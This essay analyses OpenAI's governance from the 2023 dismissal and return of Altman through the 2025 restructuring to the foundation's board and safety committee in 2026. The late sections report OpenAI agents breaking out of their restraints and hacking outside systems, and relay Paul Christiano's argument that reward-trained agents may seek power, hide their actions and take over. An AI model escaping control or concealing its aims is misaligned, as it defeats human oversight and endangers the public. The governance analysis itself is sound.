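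Removing Altman took four votes out of six. Sutskever had considered it for at least a year, but it hadn't seemed feasible. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he says he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Then several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. The investor Reid Hoffman, for example, stepped down in March 2023 over potential conflicts of interest. These unplanned vacancies gave the remaining directors their opportunity, because four votes would not have been a majority on the board of eight that Karnofsky had sat on.

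### How the directors prepared

Toner testified in 2026 that the decision began when Sutskever approached her with his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The independent directors asked him for screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it in a disappearing email and did not tell Altman about the discussions because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

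Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She also supplied several stories about other executives, which Sutskever did not check with the people involved. When asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The memo named people the directors might want to interview, but he didn't know whether anyone had spoken to them.

Toner's seat was also in question. In October she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave, and at one point supported the idea. If someone friendlier to Altman had replaced her, the four votes would have become three out of six.

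### The five days

On Friday the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and made Murati interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. SiliconANGLE (2023) lists three senior researchers who also left that day. One was Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI, so concern about risk evidently did not guarantee a researcher's support for the board.

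On Saturday the dismissal began to threaten a planned sale of employees' shares. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy the shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor, in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, reported that the deal might have closed as soon as the next month but was now in doubt. Thrive also led the investors who were trying to bring Altman back.

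That weekend the directors and Anthropic's leaders also discussed a proposal to merge the two labs under Anthropic's leadership. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about it and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner disputes this. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen and that he was wrong about the others' support. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

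On Sunday night the directors decided not to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then promised jobs in a new research subsidiary to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. Other companies were also recruiting OpenAI's researchers, but moving to those companies would have split up the teams. Microsoft's offer meant nearly everyone could leave together, and Microsoft already supplied the computing power they used.

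By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). An earlier count, about 670 out of 700, was almost the same share. Murati's name was first on the letter, three days after the board had chosen her to run the company. The executives Brad Lightcap and Jason Kwon, whose views Sutskever had reported secondhand in his memo, also signed. Sutskever signed too, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

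Investors were exploring legal action, and some customers had started talking to Anthropic and other rivals. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held out. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said the board was prepared to find out whether the staff would really quit.

The directors never gave the staff much reason to take their side. PBS reported that the board refused to give specific reasons for the dismissal. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, pressed for a fuller justification and feared the company would collapse. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she testified that Altman was at times deceptive but that she wanted him to stay.

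At one meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Closing a dangerous enough lab could serve humanity, but the board had described no such danger to the people who worked at OpenAI. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but thought the answer that weekend was "definitely" no.

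Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board of three. D'Angelo stayed, and two outsiders joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was soon back on track.

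### Complaints about candour and about safety

Taylor and Summers hired an outside law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. People outside OpenAI often took it for a dispute over safety. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

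OpenAI's short summary of WilmerHale's review is good evidence about the board's legal power, since the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate that power. It is weaker evidence about Altman's conduct, because the directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the deal that brought him back, and because OpenAI released only the summary. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow contrasts this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages.

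The directors described their complaints more fully at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Altman denied being dishonest and said he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to California Insider. The jury did not settle the matter because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

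The four witnesses' similar complaints are less persuasive than four independent accounts would be, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati and the directors relied partly on Sutskever. Murati and Sutskever had also founded their own AI companies by the time they testified. But Sutskever owned about $7 billion of OpenAI stock, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he had a large financial reason not to harm the company. The directors also had their own experience to draw on, such as learning about the ChatGPT launch from social media. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for another of Musk's companies, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about not being told.

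The most specific complaint about safety concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Sutskever's memo included a section on the dispute, based on Murati's screenshots. Under questioning, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one, though he had thought he knew at the time.

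Even this complaint was mainly about whether Altman had told the truth. In their public testimony, the directors did not identify any model that they judged too dangerous to release. But directors who cannot rely on the chief executive's reports may not find out when a model is dangerous. McCauley said she doubted that the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, argued that a board could not accept a skipped safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. So WilmerHale could be right that no safety concern caused the dismissal, even if the loss of trust mattered a great deal for safety.

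### Whether the board's control was hollow

Fan and Nguyen see the episode as an example of "the limits of board authority". In their view, employees and investors who feared instability forced the board to reverse its decision, which showed that business pressure could override safety.

OpenAI's chief executive returned without anyone having to outvote the directors or win a lawsuit against them. If nearly all the staff had left for Microsoft, the board would still have controlled the legal entity and its existing models, but it would have had almost nobody to develop new ones and would have depended on Microsoft for computing power. The board could perhaps have closed OpenAI or merged it into another lab, but it had little prospect of running a frontier lab that followed its wishes.

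It is less certain that the staff would have left. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes them as writing that they "may choose to resign". Leaving would have been expensive for them, because investors would hardly have paid a price based on an $86 billion valuation for shares in a company without employees. The planned sale therefore gave the staff a reason to hesitate before walking out, as well as a strong reason to want Altman back quickly. The directors would have learned which reason was stronger if they had waited another week, but they would have risked losing the company.

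Dismissing a popular chief executive is one of the most disruptive things a board can do. Few employees would give up their jobs because directors delayed a model by two months for more testing. The events of November 2023 are strong evidence that OpenAI's board could not replace its leader against the wishes of the staff, but much weaker evidence about whether it could have won a narrower dispute.

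### Whether better preparation would have saved it

Sutskever testified that the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced" in board matters. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a short timetable, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. The directors hadn't expected to destabilise the company. According to O'Brien and Hadero, Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". He avoided the internet for most of the weekend, while Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's employees.

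Some of the mistakes look avoidable. The directors could have interviewed the executives named in the memo and found a successor who would stay in the job. Murati and Sutskever had long discussed removing Altman, and the directors seem to have taken her complaints as a sign that she would support a dismissal. The directors could also have spoken to Microsoft before it made its own plans.

But each of these steps would have revealed the plan to more people. Sutskever feared that Altman would stop the discussions if he heard about them, and Altman could have done so by winning over one of the four directors, which would have tied the vote. The lack of preparation was therefore partly a result of the board's weakness. Even with good planning, directors who can remove a chief executive only by surprise have little practical control over him.

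This doesn't excuse the board's silence after Friday. Altman already knew he had been fired, so the directors could have given the staff a few documented examples of what he had done. They may have worried about exposing Murati as their source. Even so, employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details, in a week when their shares were at stake. A fuller explanation might not have persuaded most of them, but it could have persuaded more than the 23 who did not sign.

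### What the directors got for their seats

Altman and his supporters behaved as though control of the board was worth having. Altman had a job waiting at Microsoft but still negotiated to return to OpenAI. His conditions, which Musk's lawyer pressed him about at the trial, included removing the old board and choosing a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The employees' letter also proposed two new directors by name, including Taylor.

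The old directors won some concessions before they left: Altman and Brockman returned without board seats, D'Angelo kept his, and there would be an outside investigation. Altman rejoined the board less than four months later, in March 2024, when OpenAI announced the results of the investigation and named three new directors with backgrounds in philanthropy, law and consumer technology. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, Fortune (2023) reported, but gave it up in July 2024 while regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

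Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. OpenAI partly addressed this in August 2024 by appointing Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety, to the board. He became chair of its safety committee.

The nonprofit kept its legal power to appoint and dismiss throughout. Investors evidently thought this power still mattered, because they invested in OpenAI in October 2024 on the condition that it end the nonprofit's control within two years.

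## The plan to sell the OpenAI nonprofit's control

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company and give the nonprofit shares in exchange. A year earlier, the nonprofit's board had dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back. The new directors had to decide whether keeping control, after it had failed so publicly, would serve their mission better than shares worth tens of billions of dollars.

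### The December plan

Since 2019 the nonprofit had managed the company through an entity it wholly owned. Investors and employees could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, up to 100 times in some cases, and any profit above these caps would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The company would run its own operations. The nonprofit would hold some of the shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire a staff for charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science", a list that did not include AI safety.

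OpenAI said it needed the change to raise money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but by 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. Investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. According to Chan Loui, another $20 billion from the next funding round, in April 2025, was at risk if the company had not become fully for-profit by the end of that year. A board that refused to sell might therefore have had to replace $26.6 billion.

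### Musk's rival offer

On 10 February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion in cash for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company. They also promised to match any higher bid. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* compares the offer with a Financial Times report from January that the nonprofit might receive only about $30 billion under OpenAI's own plan.

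No person or company can own OpenAI's nonprofit, but the nonprofit can sell its assets, as many nonprofit hospitals have done. *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the proceeds of a sale to Musk would have had to go towards a nonprofit's mission, and that he would have gained control of the nonprofit's board only if the sale documents gave it to him.

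The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, called the bid Musk's attempt "to disrupt his competition" (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *'OpenAI is not for sale'*). Musk owned a rival lab, xAI, and his lawyers said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted its conversion. That suggests he cared more about stopping the plan than about owning the assets.

The directors could refuse Musk's bid on the grounds that his ownership would be bad for the mission, because a nonprofit board has no duty to take the best price (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*). But they would then have found it awkward to accept much less from OpenAI's own investors. Chan Loui told Goldman that the bid "sets a floor", since the board would have to explain why the assets were worth less or how its own deal was better. If who holds control matters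 more than the price, the board also had to explain why a company that answers to investors would be a better holder than a charity.

### How to price control

The nonprofit had two things to sell: a claim on future profits and the power to run the company.

The claim on profits was very hard to value. Chan Loui discussed it with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in late 2024. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion, and a cap of 100 times that sum is over $1 trillion, so the nonprofit might receive nothing until OpenAI had made more money than almost any company in history. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, the claim might be worthless. If it had a 99% chance of making nothing and a 1% chance of making $100 trillion, the claim would be worth about $1 trillion on average. Almost all of the value depends on the probability of extreme success, which nobody knows. Chan Loui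 pointed out that the new investors wanted the caps removed, which suggests they thought the caps might matter.

There are some comparable sales of control. Economists compare the price per share that a buyer pays for a controlling block with the market price of the same company's shares. If someone buys 40% of a company's shares at 35% above the market price, the extra payment comes to 14% of the whole company's value (0.40 × 0.35). Dyck and Zingales also found an average of 14% in *Private Benefits of Control*, which covers 412 such deals in 39 countries. Their estimates ranged from −4% to 65%.

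For OpenAI, 14% is $22 billion at the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion and $42 billion at the April 2025 valuation of $300 billion. Obsolete instead applies premiums of 20% to 70% to the whole company's value and gets $60 billion to $210 billion. Chan Loui had heard of premiums of up to 40%, but assumed they applied to the price of each share the nonprofit received. On a stake of $37.5 billion, a premium of 20% to 40% adds only $7.5 billion to $15 billion.

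These figures all estimate what a buyer would pay, and buyers pay for control largely because of how it benefits them. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Control* describes the premium as the present value of benefits that only the controlling shareholder enjoys. A charity wants control to serve its mission, so the lowest price it should accept is the amount that would let it do as much for that mission by making grants as it could by running the company.

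There may be no price high enough to make up for the charity's loss of control over OpenAI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that control lowers the chance of an AI disaster by 2 percentage points, while $10 billion in grants would lower it by 1 point. Suppose also that grants of any size would lower it by at most 1.5 points, because the field would run out of good projects and people to carry them out. The charity should then refuse every offer. But if resistance from staff and investors means that control lowers the risk by only half a point, less than $10 billion would be enough. The choice depends far more on what the board can do with its control than on any market premium.

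### The argument that no sum was enough

Not for Private Gain, an open letter of April 2025, took the first view. One of its sections is headed "No sale price can compensate for loss of control". The signatories included three Nobel laureates, Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

The signatories argued that a fair price was irrelevant. The nonprofit's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so its directors had to ask whether a sale would advance that purpose, even if the money might do good elsewhere. In principle the nonprofit could use the money to regain influence over AGI, but in practice nobody could buy as much influence as it already had. The proceeds would not even go to AI safety. The signatories compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

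They also doubted that the nonprofit would receive anything for its control. OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would exchange its existing claim on profits for shares. If the shares were worth only as much as that claim, the company would get the nonprofit's control for free.

Another concern was that the attorneys general would lose their oversight of the company once the nonprofit stopped controlling it. Only shareholders could then sue to enforce the company's mission, and most shareholders want larger profits.

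Chan Loui also pointed out that a charity needs a court's permission to change its purpose, and has to show that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. OpenAI could perhaps claim that its purpose had become impracticable, because investors would not pay for AGI while the nonprofit was in charge. But the purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, which doesn't require OpenAI to build it first. OpenAI appeared to argue that it was changing only the nonprofit's activities. Chan Loui thought this argument might work for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity was overseeing a particular company.

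OpenAI had said that AGI might make money lose its value. In a court brief described by Obsolete, the advocacy group Encode argued that if this happened, a charity that had sold control of AGI would find the proceeds worthless just when they mattered.

These arguments are flawed because they depend on the nonprofit's legal rights working in practice. The signatories were defending the control that a stronger board could have had. They partly admitted this when they asked the attorneys general to make sure the board had the staff, budget, information and will to stand up to management, because the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove those safeguards.

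### The argument for taking the money

On 80,000 Hours, Wiblin called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI perhaps priceless, but also described how a sensible director might decide to sell it. The board could in theory have kept real control, but its directors were part-time and the nonprofit had about $19 million in assets. The company was worth $157 billion, and its investors, staff and chief executive all wanted to be free of the board. If the board could no longer direct the company, it might serve the mission better by taking a large sum and working independently.

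Chan Loui thought that to justify a sale, the board would have to argue roughly that new investors, unlike the original ones, wouldn't accept the nonprofit's control, and that without their money OpenAI could lose to Google or Anthropic. On this argument, keeping control of a lab that couldn't raise money would give the nonprofit little influence over AGI.

An independent fund could also act as a watchdog over all the labs. Wiblin said that donors had once struggled to find good safety projects, but some technical research now needed tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. He insisted that the nonprofit would need cash for this, because shares it couldn't sell for ten years would be of little use if AGI arrived in five. But OpenAI was so short of cash that it would probably pay mostly in shares. Chan Loui suggested that the nonprofit should take both cash and shares,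 including some voting shares so that it kept a say in the company.

Neither of them was convinced that the nonprofit should sell its control. Wiblin noted that the nonprofit could sell 1% of the company, worth about $1.6 billion at the time, and use the money to hire its own experts and lawyers. He also wondered whether other investors might accept the old terms.

A board too weak to run the company would also have trouble getting a good price from it. The attorneys general could make up for some of this weakness, but they could just as well use their powers to help the board keep control.

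How much investors objected to the nonprofit's control is disputed. OpenAI's lawyers said in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined because of the company's structure. But they described the problem as a lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", which has more to do with the profit caps than with who appoints the directors. *Not for Private Gain* had already made this distinction, and OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 supported it. The company dropped the caps but kept a form of nonprofit control, and investors still valued it at about $500 billion.

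### The reversal in May 2025

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Taylor wrote that the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. The company would still become a public benefit corporation and remove its profit caps.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review on 9 October 2024, more than six months before the open letter. Her office hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. In late December 2024 she told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit that she would check whether OpenAI's charitable purpose would be lost and whether the terms were entirely fair, and would act if they weren't. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and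 prompting" by Jennings and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta. In a statement that TipRanks reprinted, Bonta described a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiations.

The public record doesn't show what either attorney general threatened to do in private. But OpenAI had good reason to listen, because a court fight could have delayed the restructuring past the investors' deadlines.

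The campaigners were only partly satisfied. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) explained that electing a company's directors is a much weaker power than managing the company, which the nonprofit had done until then. If the nonprofit fired directors for putting profit first, their replacements would have the same duty to balance the mission against stockholders' interests and might make the same choice. The campaigners therefore asked for a rule in the company's charter that put the mission above everything else.

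### The terms of October 2025

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. That implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135 billion, and the 47% that employees and other investors held was worth about $235 billion.

| | Sum for the nonprofit | Value of the company | Sum as a share of that value |
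|---|---|---|---|
| Reported plan, October 2024 | $37.5 billion | $150 billion | 25% |
| Reported plan, January 2025 | about $30 billion | $157 billion to $340 billion | 9% to 19% |
| Musk's bid, February 2025 | $97.4 billion | $157 billion to $300 billion | 32% to 62% |
| Final terms, October 2025 | about $130 billion | $500 billion | 26% |

The foundation's stake was worth more than four times the $30 billion reported in January, but much of the difference comes from the company's growth. A stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth about $44 billion to $96 billion by October, so the larger percentage added between $34 billion and $86 billion. Compared with the 25% reported a year earlier, it added only about $5 billion. Neither of the earlier figures was a formal offer, so nobody can say exactly how much the nonprofit gained by holding out.

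The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Such a rise would take growth of about 16.6% a year and, if the number of shares stayed the same, would make the company worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

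In exchange, the foundation gave up its right to all profits above the caps. It kept a weaker form of control but lost the old guarantee that it would govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also no longer exclude AGI.

With a two-thirds vote, shareholders can remove directors appointed by the foundation, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, shareholders other than the foundation hold 74% of the votes, so removal would need about nine tenths of their votes, including Microsoft's. This protects the foundation's directors reasonably well, although the protection would weaken if the company issued many new shares to other investors.

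The attorneys general secured several smaller conditions besides the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and see everything its directors receive. The company must give the foundation the research, technology and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

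Kolter was the only person who sat on the foundation's board but not the company's, and the agreement requires just one more within a year. Nearly all the people who are supposed to oversee the company's directors are therefore those directors themselves. California requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, which may help an honest director but won't help much with one who has come to equate the company's interests with the mission. Robert Weissman, a critic of the deal, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the company. He overlooks the attempt to dismiss Altman, though the failure of that attempt tends to support his view.

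### How much the outside campaign changed

Not for Private Gain's April letter listed six safeguards that the original plan put at risk. The final terms kept the majority of independent directors and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. They kept two others only in part. The mission comes before profit only in safety and security decisions, and the attorneys general can enforce the foundation's duties but have no such power over the company's other business. The terms dropped the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI.

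It's hard to know how much of this the campaigners caused. OpenAI reversed course 18 days after their letter and credited civic leaders as well as the attorneys general. OpenAI's chairman says in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the company made several changes because of its talks with the two offices. The rule about safety decisions is a narrower version of what the campaigners asked for in May. But Jennings says she had focused on the primacy of the mission and the nonprofit's control since the plan first appeared, and her review was well under way before the campaigners wrote to her.

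Musk's bid may also have mattered. The campaigners' May letter cites a February Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to guard against a hostile takeover. Altman and the board therefore had a selfish reason to leave the votes with a friendly charity. If that reason was decisive, OpenAI might have kept some nonprofit control without any campaign, though probably without the conditions that make that control somewhat effective.

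The campaign was probably still an excellent use of money. Suppose it cost $10 million, which seems high for a few letters, court briefs and meetings, and the nonprofit's control was worth only $42 billion, the lower of the two estimates based on whole-company premiums at the $300 billion valuation. The campaign would then have paid for itself if it raised the chance of keeping that control by one in 4,200. Even a sceptic who gives most of the credit to Jennings, Bonta and Musk might accept that it made that much difference. The calculation assumes that the nonprofit will use its control well, and the campaign would look like a much worse use of money if the foundation's board simply approved whatever the company wanted.

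The campaigners also had an advantage they would not have at most other labs. Because OpenAI was a charity, two public officials had the power to block the deal, and they needed only good arguments and evidence to use it. People outside the lab helped the nonprofit keep its position there, and they spent a tiny fraction of what Musk had offered to buy it.

### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk did not accept the October settlement. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Musk claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had unjustly enriched themselves and broken a charitable trust, meaning a binding commitment to use his donations for a charitable purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court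 to unwind the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust.

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony and decided on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

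The jury therefore did not decide whether Musk's early dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, or whether turning OpenAI into a commercial company had violated it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because Musk's deadline for suing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

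## The OpenAI Foundation's use of its control and its money

Musk lost in court, so the October 2025 settlement remains in force, and the OpenAI Foundation still controls the company and owns a fortune in its shares. By December 2026 it had held both the control and the shares for a little over a year.

### Nine directors on both boards

The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, but it shares with the other shareholders the right to dismiss them, as Not For Private Gain noted soon after the settlement. How independently the foundation uses these rights depends on who sits on its own board.

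In June 2026 that board had eight members, and all except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board. In July the OpenAI Foundation announced two more directors: David Vélez, who founded the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. Both also joined the company's board. In September Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined only the foundation's board. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors therefore also sit on the company's board.

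To replace a company director who kept putting revenue ahead of safety, the foundation would need six votes if all eleven of its directors voted. Kolter and Christiano have two votes, so at least four would have to come from the other nine directors, who also sit on the company's board and may have backed the decisions in question. One of the nine is Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

Some overlap between the foundation's board and the company's is useful. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media, and people who also sit on the company's board are less likely to miss such news. But the foundation can get this information without sharing directors, because Kolter and Christiano can both attend the company's board meetings without a vote.

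The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the company a year after the settlement, says of governance that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It also lists business dealings in which directors have a personal interest. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, a software company and OpenAI business partner. These interests give some of the people who are supposed to restrain the company a further reason to want it to grow, though they don't prove that anyone made a bad decision about safety.

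### What the safety committee can block

Most of the foundation's power over safety lies with Kolter's committee, which can halt a model's release. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the committee makes the final decision on new models such as Astra, which OpenAI had released shortly before.

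Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions in the settlement but described another as the most important. It requires the company's own directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

No public record shows that the committee has used its power to stop a release. OpenAI did shelve a model in September 2026, but its safety chief attributed the decision to the company's own alignment tests. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their restraints and hacked into outside computer systems. By the time Christiano joined the board, Kolter had not commented publicly on these incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

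This silence may mean that the veto works without being used, because a company that expects the committee to reject a dangerous model has a reason to fix the model before asking for approval. It may also mean that the committee approves everything. The foundation could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many releases the committee has reviewed, how long each review took and what changes the committee required. The foundation may have legal reasons to say little about the summer's incidents, since California's attorney general is investigating one of them, but those reasons wouldn't apply to figures about other models.

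The settlement requires the foundation to give the committee enough staff and money, but the *OpenAI Report Card* relays doubts about whether the foundation has done so. The committee is a handful of part-time directors who can't test a frontier model themselves. Without their own experts, they would have to judge a release mainly on evidence from the people who want to go ahead with it.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

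Christiano advised Open Philanthropy when it paid for its seat on OpenAI's board, and he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback there, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, and worked on testing frontier models for the US government.

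The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that he would join its board and the safety committee. It said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He argued that once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, every improvement gives a lab more and better researchers, and AI could advance more in six months than in nearly all of the past decade. Labs also train agents to maximize reward, which may lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If labs build superintelligent systems before they solve this problem, he expected humanity to lose control of them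 permanently, and most people could die.

He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these figures subjective beliefs. He thought governments would have to coordinate to make the risk acceptable, but he joined because a developer can do a lot by itself, for example by slowing down or sharing evidence about the dangers. He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee he joined has produced very little that outsiders could verify, though it may do more in private.

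Two months later he was more worried. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was reacting partly to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He also said both companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security, because "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside their systems. He thought the repairs might take six to twelve months.

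Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share his view. Still, few companies have a director who publicly tells them to stop some of their most valuable research. He clearly still speaks out as a director, but his seat may not give him much power over what he most wants to change. The committee's power to stop releases doesn't cover research on improving algorithms. Under Not For Private Gain's interpretation of the settlement, the committee also has approval rights over safety and security decisions generally. He could argue that research on poorly protected systems is one of those decisions, but he would have to persuade the other members.

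Christiano's appointment also took an experienced evaluator away from the government's tests of every lab's models. He remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates frontier models, but he now has to stay out of all its model evaluations and all its work on OpenAI. If he changes little at OpenAI, his joining could leave the public worse off.

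The critics object to the timing of Christiano's appointment. The settlement gave the foundation a year to appoint a second director who did not sit on the company's board, and the foundation appointed him about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "the bare minimum" and suggests it may have been a publicity move during an uproar about OpenAI's safety. It is right that the foundation showed no hurry to make its board more independent. If Vélez and Vince had joined only the foundation's board in July, four of its eleven directors would now sit only there. But Christiano thinks that AI might soon kill most people, and the settlement did not require a director with that view. A company looking for good publicity could have chosen someone much less likely to embarrass it.

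### A fortune in OpenAI shares

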